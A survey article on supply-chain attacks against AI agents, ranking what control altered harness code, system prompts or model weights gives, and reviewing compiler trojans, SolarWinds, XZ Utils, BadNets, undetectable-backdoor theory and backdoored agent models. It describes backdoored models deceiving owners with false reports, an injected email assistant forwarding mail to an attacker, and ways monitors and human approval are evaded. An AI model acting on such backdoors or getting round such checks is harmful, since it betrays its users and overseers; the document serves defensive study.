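# Supply-chain compromise of AI agents: altered code, system prompts and models

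## The parts of an AI agent and what control of each part gives

An AI agent is a program that calls a language model in a loop and carries out the actions the model chooses, such as sending an email, editing a file or paying a bill. Few users build one from scratch. The program code usually comes from a software company or an open-source project, the model from the company that trained it, and the written instructions from whoever set up the agent for a particular job. These suppliers, and the people and systems that store or deliver their work before or while the agent runs, make up the agent's supply chain.

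In a supply-chain compromise, an attacker alters one of the agent's parts on its way to the user. The user installs what looks like the usual product and gives it the usual passwords, and the altered part then acts with the user's permissions. The order in which the parts work determines how much control each one gives. An attacker who controls the program code can make the agent do anything it is permitted to do. An attacker who controls the model controls the agent only where the code carries out whatever the model requests, and one who controls the written instructions does so only as far as the model obeys them.

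### The agent loop

Engineers use the word "harness" for everything in an agent except the model. The harness is ordinary program code that builds the model's input, runs the actions and keeps the logs. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, credits a series of articles from the software company LangChain in early 2026 with spreading the equation "agent = model + harness". *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives a stricter definition, which requires four elements at runtime: a loop, an interface to tools, a way to manage what enters the model's input, and control mechanisms such as limits and verification. An agent's own safety checks are control mechanisms, so they are part of the harness.

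*Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) treats an agent's model as a learned function from an input to an output. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, normally stay the same from one call to the next. It has no memory of earlier calls, so it can use information from them only if the harness puts that information back into its input. The cycle below follows Anthropic's developer documentation. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes much the same cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent.

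1. The harness assembles the input. At the top stands the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent's operator places before everything else the model reads. Descriptions of the available tools follow, then the history of the session, then whatever is new: the user's request or, in later rounds, the result of the last action.
2. The model returns text for the user, a tool call, or both. A tool call is a structured request that names an action and its details, for example a payment with an amount and a payee.
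3. The harness compares the tool call with whatever rules its programmers wrote, which may be none, and runs it or refuses it.
4. The harness adds the result to the history, writes its log and goes back to the beginning. The loop ends when the model answers without requesting another tool.

The system prompt often has several authors. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes a harness whose code assembles the prompt at start-up from modules: a persona, memory from earlier sessions, guidance on each tool, facts about the machine, rules of behaviour, and skills. A skill is a downloadable folder of instructions, often with scripts, for doing a particular task. Anyone who can write to one of these modules can write part of the system prompt.

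| Part | Usual supplier | Route to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | A software company or open-source project, plus the writers of every package it includes | Download and later updates, often from a registry such as PyPI or npm |
| System prompt | The operator, plus the writers of any skills and tool descriptions | Files inside the harness, or text that the harness fetches at start-up |
| Weights | The company that trained the model, or someone who retrained it | Requests to the supplier's servers, or a file from a registry such as Hugging Face |
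| Tools | The harness maker or third parties | Bundled with the harness, or connected as outside services |
| Observations | Anyone who can send an email or publish a web page | The agent fetches them as it works |
| Credentials | The user or the user's employer | Set-up of the agent |

A registry is a public store from which people download software packages, models or skills. The parts in the table may come from different suppliers. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) reports that Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs on a user's own machine, also works with models from other suppliers. A user may therefore trust the maker of the harness but know little about the source of the model. Some users also place a router between the harness and the model. A router is a service that passes the agent's requests to one or more model providers and returns the answers.

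*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts the parties around an agent into six classes by how much they are trusted, with developers highest and the outside environment lowest. It lists the trust level of suppliers as "None (assumed)". In practice, agents treat the packages and models on their machines as benign, as Chu also observes, and no step in the loop above checks where a part came from. Provenance is verifiable evidence of who built a component, from what source and by what process. It narrows the gap between assumed and actual trust only where suppliers publish it and users check it.

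### One step as a formula

One round of the loop fits on a line:

*a = run( model( build( p, h, o ), w ) )*

Here *p* is the system prompt, *h* the history, *o* the new observations and *w* the weights. The harness contains *build*, which assembles the model's input, and *run*, which checks the model's output and carries it out. If *c* stands for all the harness code and *o* includes the history, the formula shortens to *a = F(c, p, w, o)*. The action depends on code, prompt, weights and observations, and an attacker can try to change it through any of them.

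Let *K* be the set of actions that the agent's credentials permit and that no check outside the agent blocks. An action outside *K* has no effect, whichever part of the agent produced it. An attacker has full control of the agent if they can cause any action in *K* at any time.

For example, a small firm might use an assistant that reads the office mailbox, sends replies and pays invoices. The harness makes a payment only if the payee is on its list of the firm's suppliers. The bank limits payments made with the assistant's credential to 1,000 euros a day. The harness also writes a log, which the owner reads on Fridays.

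**Altered code.** The attacker can replace *run* with a function that pays them 1,000 euros every morning without calling the model, even when there is no invoice in the mailbox. The supplier list doesn't prevent this, because the attacker has rewritten the code that checked it. Friday's log still shows ordinary invoices, because the altered code also writes the log. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) assigns reasoning to the model and all execution, memory, communication and logging to the harness, so an attacker who controls the harness code controls all four of those functions.

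Altered code can also act outside the agent's tools. The tool list restricts the model, but the harness has the rights of its user account and holds the mailbox password. An altered harness can therefore copy the whole mailbox without making anything that looks like a tool call. It can also send the model the attacker's own requests for language tasks, such as picking out the confidential letters.

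**Altered weights.** The attacker decides every output, but each one still passes through an unaltered *run*. The supplier list check blocks a payment to the attacker's account, and the unaltered log records the attempt. This assistant's checks still allow many harmful actions. The model can email the firm's correspondence to anyone, because nothing restricts the recipients. It can pay a genuine supplier twice. It can also send the owner false reports that everything is in order, since it writes the sentences the owner reads.

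Someone who supplies a file of weights also has to prepare the attack in advance. The adversary in *SynChain* (2026), a study of altered models in agents that operate a computer, does not control the user's future tasks, cannot see the private workspace and cannot modify the agent framework. Such a supplier usually relies on a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that typically stays dormant until a trigger appears, such as a word or a date. A supplier who serves the model from his own machines can instead choose each answer as the request arrives. *SynChain* includes both kinds of supplier, and both aim to make the agent write reusable files, such as skills, that the agent system will trust in later tasks. If the agent is allowed to write to the folder that holds its own harness, a model with altered weights can also alter the harness code.

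**An attacker who alters the system prompt** changes what the model reads, but the model is unaltered and an unaltered harness still checks its output. An added instruction to copy all invoices to an outside address works only if the model obeys it. The model may instead refuse or mention the odd instruction to the owner. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attacker's intended behaviour occurs. An attacker can also make the instruction conditional. Members of Microsoft's AI Red Team, a group that attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses, described such a case in April 2025. In the scenario in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues), an intruder adds a step to the process that sets up new agents. The step appends text to every new system prompt, and that text takes effect only when a user's request contains a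 certain pattern. This creates a backdoor without changing the model's weights.

Models differ in how closely they follow text in a prompt. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested a guardrail, added to the prompt, that was meant to make two open models resist an attacker's planted requests. Obedience to the attacker fell from 86% to 55% with Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 67% to 65% with Qwen2.5-1.5B. The same kind of instruction can therefore work quite well on one model and hardly at all on another, and an attacker who alters a prompt faces the same uncertainty. Because both models are small and the added text was defensive, the results are weak evidence of how often a leading model would follow a malicious system prompt.

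### Ranking the three kinds of control

Write *R(x)* for the set of effects that an attacker can at best bring about by altering part *x* alone. Then

*R(p) ⊆ R(w) ⊆ R(c) = K*

where ⊆ means "lies within". Any output that an altered prompt could draw from the honest model, suitably altered weights could return under the honest prompt. Any tool call that an honest harness would run, altered code could run with no model at all. Altered code therefore reaches everything in *K*, and the claim of full control holds for it without further conditions. The payment assistant shows the gaps between the sets:

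| Attacker's aim | Altered code | Altered weights | Altered system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the firm's mail to an outsider | Yes | Yes | If the model obeys |
| Pay a genuine supplier twice | Yes | Yes | If the model obeys |
| Pay an account that is not on the list | Yes | No | No |
| Falsify the harness's log | Yes | No | No |
| Spend more than 1,000 euros in a day | No | No | No |

The size of these gaps depends on the agent. If a coding agent's harness runs every command the model proposes, nothing blocks commands from a model with altered weights. *R(w)* then covers nearly all of *K*, including the log file if the model's commands can reach it. Similarly, a very obedient model narrows the gap between the control gained by altering the prompt and by altering the weights. The claim that any one alteration gives full control is therefore false in general but close to true for a loosely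 built agent.

The ranking also doesn't account for how much effort an alteration takes or how visible it is. A person who opens the right file can read an altered system prompt, but can't learn anything by reading a model's weights, which are billions of numbers.

### Permissions and outside checks as the outer limit

The bottom row of the table is the same for all three alterations because the bank's limit does not depend on *c*, *p* or *w*. If the firm had written the daily limit into the harness instead, altered code would have removed it, and the account balance would have been the next barrier.

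To measure this for a compromised model, Aljumaily and colleagues built a test environment with 13 tasks and 12 tools. They simulated a model that always obeys the attacker and tries every attack in a fixed library. With no defence, or with defences that are part of the prompt or try to detect hostile text, every episode ended in a severe action, such as running a system command or sending out confidential data. A plain list of permitted tools still let severe actions through in 62% of episodes. Stricter checks on the details of each call reduced this to 8%, and a monitor that tied every permission to the user's current task reduced it to zero.

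Even then, 23% of the episodes contained some unauthorised effect. These were permitted actions with bad contents, such as a report with false statements or an email with a fraudulent link. Checking call details further would not remove them, because the calls are valid. These effects are the part of *R(w)* that remains even with a good harness.

The attacker was simulated, and a real compromised model might find attacks outside the library. A smaller trial with the two real Qwen models supports the same conclusion, though only against fixed attacks. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of episodes, and the monitor let through 1.3% and 7.7%. But Aljumaily and colleagues treat any compromise of the monitor, its policy or the tools as out of scope. If the monitor ships inside the harness package, whoever alters the package can delete the monitor.

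A check further out still works in that case, and it reduces the number of suppliers that must be trusted. *AgentBouncer* (2026) checks system calls, the requests that every program must make to the operating system to open a file or a network connection. Its threat model covers malicious scripts on the machine and tools that behave differently from their descriptions, but still assumes that the core of the operating system, the installed system tools and the model provider can be trusted.

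Human approval is a weak check when it stands alone. In the simulation of Aljumaily and colleagues, a compromised model that could keep asking a human reviewer for approval achieved a severe action in every episode. The share was still 92.6% when the simulated reviewer never tired, because a small chance of a mistake adds up over many requests. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) reports that bypassing human approval was the weakness its testers exploited most consistently over a year. One remedy it proposes is to compose the approval message from the underlying tool call and disregard the agent's own description of it. That helps against a model that misdescribes its actions, but altered code can defeat it, because in many agents the harness draws the approval window and could display one payment while sending another.

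The remaining factor is the size of *K* itself. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of a tool as a function of the tool, its arguments and an execution context that includes credentials. It notes that operators frequently give agents broad permissions and long-lived credentials so that tasks will go through. Every unneeded permission adds to what an attacker can do through any of the three alterations. The remedy is least privilege, which means giving a program only the rights its task requires. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, lists it among the controls that contain a successful attack, along with isolation of the program, network restrictions and narrowly scoped credentials. For the payment assistant, a bank limit of 200 euros instead of 1,000 cuts the daily loss by four fifths, whichever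 part the attacker altered. The mailbox has no equivalent limit, so an agent that may read all the mail can leak all of it in one session unless someone restricts which mail it can open or where its machine can send data.

### How prompt injection differs

In prompt injection, the attacker instead hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, and the model obeys them as if they came from its operator. In the formula, the attacker writes part of *o* and does not change *c*, *p* or *w*. He needs no access to any supplier; for the payment assistant, an email to the office address is enough. Bryan et al. tested a lasting version on an email assistant with a memory. A planted message put an instruction into the memory, and when a colleague later wrote about an ordinary technical matter, the assistant answered her and then forwarded the thread to the attacker.

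An altered system prompt could have produced the same behaviour. The two attacks differ in how much authority the attacker's text has. Chu gives the usual order of authority, from highest to lowest, as developer, operator, user and environment. Injection succeeds when the model treats text from the environment as authoritative. A model that obeys an altered system prompt is following the highest-ranking text in its input, as its makers intended. Training a model to follow its system prompt and ignore instructions elsewhere therefore protects against injection but, if anything, makes an altered prompt more dependable for the attacker.

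An altered part is also present from the first step of every session for every user who installed it, whereas an injected instruction has no effect until an agent reads it. Each reading is a separate attempt that can fail.

Writers disagree about which attacks count as supply-chain attacks. Yang and colleagues call anyone who plants text on a public web page a "runtime supplier", although by their own definition this adversary does not alter weights, system prompts or hosting. Microsoft uses "agentic supply chain compromise" for plugins, prompt templates and tool descriptions that contain hostile instructions in plain language and change no program file. Truong-Le and colleagues classify attacks by mechanism. They assign an attack to the supply chain when a reusable component, such as a package or skill, is essential to it, and to injection when it relies on the model confusing instructions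 with data. Their definition is the most practical of the three because it separates what a user can inspect before installation from what arrives only while the agent is working.

The distinction matters most for defence, because most defences against injection assume in their threat models that the code, prompt and model are uncompromised. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the field's standard threat model as one in which the system prompt has high integrity and the attacker has no control of the weights or the layer that enforces the rules. In *AgentSecBench* (2026), the attacker can write retrieved content and tool outputs but cannot edit the system prompt or the defence's code. *AgentArmor* (2025), which examines an agent's planned steps before any tool runs, assumes the model is trustworthy and excludes backdoors and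 deceptive tools.

This is necessary because a defence can classify an instruction as injected only if it has some standard of which instructions are legitimate, and the honest parts supply that standard. *SecPO* (2026) defines the problem as one in which the agent receives inputs labelled as trusted or untrusted, and its defence trains the model to follow only the trusted prompt. This requires an honest harness that labels the inputs correctly and a trusted prompt that expresses what the operator wants. If altered code labels the attacker's text as trusted, the trained model will follow it. The training also doesn't help a user whose supplier has delivered different weights. The defence in *Render Before Reading* (2026) turns all untrusted text into a picture before the model sees it, because models follow instructions in pictures less readily, but an altered system prompt would still arrive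 as text.

Checks outside the model can make part of the assumption unnecessary. The monitor of Aljumaily and colleagues does not depend on trustworthy weights. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) allows for a model that follows any instruction it has read, but assumes that the attacker does not control the agent's plan, the monitor or the trusted inputs. It leaves to later work the case of a model that inspects a secret before deciding whether to follow an instruction, which a backdoored model might well do.

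Chu proves that a defence that reads only one layer of an agent detects an attack on another layer no better than no defence at all. The proof assumes that the attack leaves no trace in the layer the defence reads, which makes the result nearly true by definition. Altered weights do leave a trace, because they can act on the world only through tool calls. The payment assistant's harness can block a transfer to an unknown account without any information about the model that requested it.

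## 1984 to 2022: Tampering with compilers, updates and neural networks

An agent's harness is ordinary software, and programmers worried about inherited software long before there were agents. The best-known statement of the problem is *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), the Turing Award lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system. It describes a backdoor that nobody could find by reading the source code, because the source code no longer contained it.

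### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write readable source code. A program called a compiler translates it into an executable, the file of machine instructions that the computer runs. A reviewer reads the source and assumes the executable does the same thing. Thompson showed in three stages how that assumption can fail.

1. He started with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. Such a program can carry any amount of extra material and will copy that as well.
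2. He then pointed out that a compiler can retain a fact that its source no longer states. Programmers write the C compiler in C, so each version translates the source of the next. To teach it a symbol for the vertical tab character, a programmer writes the character's number, 11, into the source and compiles once. After that, the source can define the symbol by using the symbol. The number now exists only in the executable, which passes it on whenever it compiles a successor.
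3. Thompson passed on a backdoor in the same way. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it met the source of the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password he knew. A second change made it recognise its own source and insert both changes again, with the copying trick from the first stage. He compiled this version, installed it and restored the clean source.

From then on, anyone who compiled the login program got the backdoor, and anyone who recompiled the compiler from its clean source got another corrupted compiler. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He added that he could have picked any program that handles other programs, down to the processor's microcode, where the tampering would be even harder to detect. Taken literally, his rule would forbid nearly all use of computers. In the lecture's subtitle, he makes the more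 practical suggestion that it may matter more to trust the people who wrote the software.

The same gap exists for agents. Someone who reads a harness's source on a public website and then installs the ready-made package has not reviewed the package itself.

Thompson took the idea from an Air Force study of the Multics operating system, which Paul Karger and Roger Schell published in 1974, and implemented it. The programmer Russ Cox asked him for the code and ran it on an emulator. Cox's *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) reports that the code consists of 99 lines and a 20-line script, and that Thompson had finished it by June 1975. Thompson let one other group at Bell Labs copy the corrupted compiler. Accounts of what followed differ. David Wheeler's dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009), states that nobody ever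 detected the attack. Cox compared several accounts and concluded that the group noticed its compiler growing each time it compiled itself, because of a bug in Thompson's code, and eventually got back to a clean one. Thompson recalled in 2023 that the group broke the backdoor without finding out what it was.

### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's dissertation develops a test for this attack, which Henry Spencer had sketched in a short online post in 1998. The tester has a suspect compiler *A* and its published source *s*, and needs a second compiler *T* of different origin. Write *c(s, X)* for the executable that compiler *X* produces from *s*. In the simplest case, *A* is supposed to be the result of compiling *s* with a compiler that was itself made from *s*. The test then has two steps and a comparison:

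*B₁ = c(s, T)*

*B₂ = c(s, B₁)*

*Is B₂ identical to A, bit for bit?*

*B₁* will not match *A*, because a different compiler made it. But it is a translation of the same source, so it should behave as *A* would without a backdoor, and two compilers that behave alike produce the same output from the same input. *A* took no part in making *B₂*, so a backdoor that *A* inherited from its predecessors cannot enter *B₂* that way. If *A* contains such a backdoor, *A* and *B₂* differ. If the makers of *A* used a parent compiler with different source, the first step compiles the parent's source instead.

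Wheeler proved formally that the test works under certain assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that contained a deliberate backdoor. The most important assumption is that nothing in *T*, the computers that run the test or the tool that compares the files would affect the result. *T* may be slow or unfit for daily use, and may even contain malicious code that does not affect the test, but it must interpret the programming language as *s* requires. The compiler must also be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. Many programs fail this last condition for trivial reasons. When Cox built Thompson's compiler twice, the results differed because each executable recorded the name of its source file, and modern builds often record the time or the user's name.

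The test therefore still requires trust, but it makes the attacker's job harder, because he has to corrupt both *A* and *T*, as well as any other compiler used to repeat the test. A match shows only that the executable corresponds to the source *s*, so somebody still has to read *s* to check that it is harmless.

### SolarWinds and XZ Utils

In December 2020 the security company FireEye disclosed that intruders had tampered with Orion, a SolarWinds program that businesses use to monitor their networks. The intruders had planted software on the system that built Orion, and during a build this software replaced a genuine file with an altered one. As in Thompson's attack, the company's own source code stayed clean. Starting in March 2020, SolarWinds distributed the result as an official update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, though the intruders then exploited only a small fraction of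 them.

The update carried a valid digital signature, a mathematical check that a file comes from the holder of a particular secret key and has not changed since it was signed. The signature ruled out tampering on the way to the customer, but SolarWinds had signed the update without knowing that attackers had already altered it. Customers could not rebuild Orion and compare the files, because SolarWinds does not publish its source code.

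The attack on XZ Utils was discovered in March 2024, after this period, but it is useful to compare with SolarWinds because the attacker took over a different part of the supply chain, the role of maintainer. XZ Utils is a set of open-source compression tools widely used on Linux. Someone using the name "Jia Tan" contributed diligently for more than two years and gained the right to change the code and publish releases, according to Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) dates the attacker's first release to December 2022 and the first malicious change to January 2024. Only eight of the attacker's changes contained malicious code. The rest looked like normal open-source work, and some of it was useful.

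The backdoor reached the remote-login service of several Linux distributions and let its owner run code with full administrator rights. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) notes that it received 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale. The signatures were valid here too, in this case because the attacker legitimately held the key. Lasse Collin, the project's original maintainer, who writes as Larhzu, confirms in *xz backdoor* that Jia Tan created and signed both compromised releases. Thompson's advice to trust the people who write the software would not have helped much either, since Jia Tan had earned trust the way maintainers usually do.

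The case gives mixed evidence about open source. Review of the public code did not catch the backdoor. Most of it was hidden in files that looked like test data, and the code that activated it was in the release archives but not in the public repository. Andres Freund explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that he started looking because of odd symptoms, including remote logins that took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He says he is not a security researcher, but he could trace the delay to its cause because the code and its history were public. He published his findings 34 days after the first compromised release, when the affected versions had mostly reached only pre-release distributions. The Linux news site LWN judged in *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* that the backdoor had apparently been discovered before anyone used it. The compromise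 of the Orion update, by contrast, went unnoticed for about nine months. Two cases can't establish that open source is safer in general, and Freund's discovery owed a good deal to luck, as did the one at Bell Labs.

### BadNets

Training a neural network is a little like compiling a program, with data and a training procedure as input and weights as output. But nobody can read the weights and compare them with the data. Training also normally uses random numbers, so two untampered runs can give different weights, and a mismatch in Wheeler's bit-for-bit comparison would not prove tampering.

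*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) showed that a dishonest trainer could make a neural network mislabel images that carry a trigger while it still classified other images accurately. In the paper's set-up, a user sends a network's structure and the training data to an outside trainer, who returns the weights. The user accepts the network only if it is accurate enough on test images that the trainer has never seen. The trainer can't add a separate trigger detector, because that would change the structure, so the same weights must encode both the genuine task and the response to the trigger. To produce such weights, the trainer adds copies of training images that carry the trigger and a false label to the training data.

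Gu and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits and American traffic signs. The trigger for the digits was a bright mark in the corner of the image, which made the network read each digit as the next one up. For the traffic signs, it was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, which made the network classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

| Task and trigger | Honest network, clean images: correct | Backdoored network, clean images: correct | Backdoored network, triggered images: attacker's answer |
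|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, bright mark | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Signs, yellow square | 90.0% | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Signs, picture of a bomb | 90.0% | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Signs, picture of a flower | 90.0% | 90.2% | 93.7% |

A user who checks only overall accuracy would accept all four backdoored networks, though perhaps with doubts about the third, whose accuracy on speed-limit signs had fallen from 88.3% to 76.3%. That drop might look suspicious next to a clean network's results, but a user who outsources training usually has no clean network for comparison. The trigger also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

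BadNets also tested what happens when a user downloads a backdoored network and retrains part of it for a new task, in this case recognizing Swedish signs. The trigger in this network caused random errors and had cut accuracy on American signs to 1.3%. After retraining on clean Swedish images, the network scored 74.9% without the trigger and 61.6% with it, while a network with no backdoor scored 72.7% and 70.2% after the same retraining. The backdoor survived but was much weaker. When the attacker amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger twentyfold before handing over the network, its scores fell to 68.3% without the trigger and 45.1% with it.

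Those neurons were also evidence of the tampering. Gu and colleagues found three groups of them that activated only when the trigger was present. Later detection methods are designed to find this kind of trace.

### The 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that a trainer can plant a backdoor in certain models without leaving a usable trace, provided that some standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

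Their proof concerns classifiers, models that sort each input into one of two classes, +1 or −1. Where honest training would produce a classifier *h*, the attacker's procedure produces a classifier *h′* and a secret key *k*. With the key, the attacker can turn any input *x* into a nearly identical *x′* that *h′* puts in the opposite class, so that *h′(x′) = −h′(x)*. In their example, a bank buys a loan-approval model, and the seller could then charge applicants for advice on how to change the last few digits of the requested amount so that the model approves the loan.

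"Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm can tell *h′* from *h* noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In the black-box version of the definition, the tester can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In the white-box version, the tester also sees the complete network with all its weights.

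**The black-box result** covers any classifier and uses digital signatures, the technique that protects software updates. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature on it. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's answer. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. Seeing examples of triggered inputs doesn't help anyone make new ones. The proof assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse (one-way functions), which most of cryptography also assumes. Goldwasser and colleagues made no attempt to hide the added component from someone who inspects the network.

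**The white-box result** is stronger but covers far fewer models. Its main case is a method called random Fourier features, which produces a network with one hidden layer:

*h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos( 2π( gᵢ·x + bᵢ ) ) )*

The method draws the vectors *gᵢ* at random and trains only the output weights *wᵢ*. The attacker follows the method but draws the *gᵢ* from a distribution in which *gᵢ·k* is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding *k* to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn. Since *cos(2π(t + ½)) = −cos(2πt)*, every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

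To spot the doctored vectors, a tester would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. This is at least as hard as finding short vectors in high-dimensional grids of points, which cryptographers believe is infeasible even for quantum computers. Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron. It relies on the difficulty of finding a faint pattern planted in random data. With both constructions, but not with the signature method, anyone who sees an input before and after the change can find *k* by subtracting one from the other.

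A customer might demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. That isn't enough here, because the attacker tampers only with the random numbers. The customer would also have to supply those numbers, or have several servers, at least one of them honest, generate them jointly. Even then, this defence helps only customers who can specify the training themselves, not those who download a finished model.

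### Why the theorem does not settle the case of language models

The white-box proof requires a layer whose initial random weights stay unchanged. Developers of large language models also start from random weights, but they then adjust them step by step, using gradient descent, to reduce the model's errors. The proof does not guarantee that the backdoor or its disguise would survive this training. For that reason, Goldwasser and colleagues call their construction a proof of concept and leave survival as an open question.

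The black-box construction applies more widely, and the paper shows that an attacker can make it immune to later gradient descent. But the backdoor is guaranteed to stay hidden only from testers who cannot inspect the network, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can inspect it. The paper's definition of a backdoor also fits language models poorly. It covers a single binary decision about a list of numbers that the attacker can change slightly, whereas a language model reads words and an agent may need many steps to do harm.

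The theorem does not imply that every backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted through poisoned training data, as in BadNets, would probably not meet their definition of undetectable. Most research on backdoored language models also uses poisoned data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit. If a model can learn the rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker's training fails too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both attack and recovery succeeded when the rule depended on one secret position in the input. When Kaneko built the rule on a hard cryptographic problem, both did no better than chance.

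Kaneko's result does not contradict the 2022 theorem, in which the attacker tampers with random numbers rather than labels. A supplier of weights can do either, or write the weights directly. Kaneko's result also concerns recovering the trigger rule rather than detecting a backdoor. It assumes the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, which someone who has just downloaded a model normally lacks.

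## 2023 to 2025: Backdoored models that act

The backdoored networks of 2017 could at worst mislabel a picture, but a backdoor in an agent's model can make the agent send a file to a stranger or buy something nobody ordered. Between 2023 and 2025, researchers studied how such a model could reach its users, how much poisoned data an attacker needs to make one, and whether the backdoor survives further training. Most used models with 13 billion or fewer parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights). Leading commercial agents run on much larger models, so the percentages below show that an attack can work but are not estimates of how well it would work on those agents.

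### How an altered model reaches its users

People who run a model on their own machine usually download it from a registry, where each address consists of an account name and a model name. In 2023 the company Mithril Security showed that an attacker could distribute an altered model under a lookalike address. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin describe how they changed one fact in GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters, and uploaded the result to Hugging Face. They chose the account name EleuterAI, one letter short of EleutherAI, the research group that built the original. The altered model credited the first Moon landing to Yuri Gagarin but performed as before on other subjects, so standard benchmarks did not reveal the change. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, the fake page carried a notice that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for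 research only, but the notice did not mention the false answer.

Analytics Vidhya's *PoisonGPT* identifies the editing method as ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, which changes a stored fact without retraining the model. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers *x*, which represents the text so far, by a table of weights *W*. A rank-one edit adds to *W* the product of two lists, *u* and *v*:

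*(W + uvᵀ)x = Wx + (v·x)u*

The extra term is large only when *x* resembles *v*. If *v* matches the model's representation of one subject, such as the first Moon landing, the edit changes the model's answers about that subject and almost nothing else. A benchmark with thousands of general questions will show a difference only if it includes a question about that subject.

PoisonGPT gave its makers little control. GPT-J-6B was not running an agent, so the false fact could mislead a reader but not trigger an action. The attack also depended on users overlooking a missing letter, because Mithril could not have put the file on EleutherAI's own page. Analytics Vidhya notes that Hugging Face lets only authorised administrators upload there.

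An attacker who re-registers an old account name can fool even careful users, because the address is the one the original developers published. If an organisation deletes or renames its account and the registry later lets someone else take the old name, programs that still use the old address, and people following old tutorials, will download whatever the new owner uploads. A program can guard against this by requesting a specific version and checking its fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents, rather than requesting the latest version under a name.

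A model file can also contain ordinary malicious code. Pickle, a widely used Python file format, stores instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, which run when a program loads the file. An attacker can add instructions that run with the user's rights before the model is used. This gives the attacker the fuller control that comes with altered code, even if the weights are genuine. The newer safetensors format stores only numbers and their descriptions, so loading it runs no code, but the weights it stores can still contain a backdoor.

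In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) distinguishes malicious code from backdoored weights because investigators need different evidence to find them and different remedies to remove them, even though both can cause the same loss of data. He also points out that a model on a machine cut off from the network cannot send data to an attacker, whatever its weights contain.

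### Whether a backdoor survives safety training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, developers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller datasets, to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. A backdoor inserted at an early stage is useful to an attacker only if the later stages leave it intact.

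In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to misbehave when specific phrases appeared, and the backdoors persisted through later safety training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that these backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models, which suggests that scale alone will not solve the problem. They also note that Hubinger and colleagues did not plant them during pretraining. The result therefore applies most directly to a supplier who controls the training, and it doesn't show that someone who can only publish web pages could do the same.

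The evidence on backdoors introduced during pretraining is thin. Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish persisted through two kinds of post-training. Their models had at most 7 billion parameters, and the larger ones were trained on less text than developers would normally use. Souly and colleagues call the findings on persistence inconclusive.

### The first backdoors aimed at an agent's actions

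In 2024 two groups planted backdoors that changed what an agent did. In *Watch Out for Your Agents! Investigating Backdoor Threats to LLM-Based Agents*, Yang, Bi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the open model Llama-2-7B-Chat on traces, which are step-by-step records of what an agent read and did. They altered a few traces so that the agent behaved normally up to some step and followed the attacker's plan from then on.

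Their main example was a shopping agent backdoored to buy Adidas when customers wanted sneakers. In one version, the word "sneakers" in the customer's request triggered the attack, and the agent searched only for Adidas from the start. In the other, the agent searched normally, but if Adidas sneakers appeared among the results, it bought them even where other products might have suited the customer better. The table gives the attack success rate for each version.

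| Altered traces in the training data | Trigger in the customer's request | Trigger in the search results |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 9% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 51% | 48% |
| 20 | 73% | 49% |
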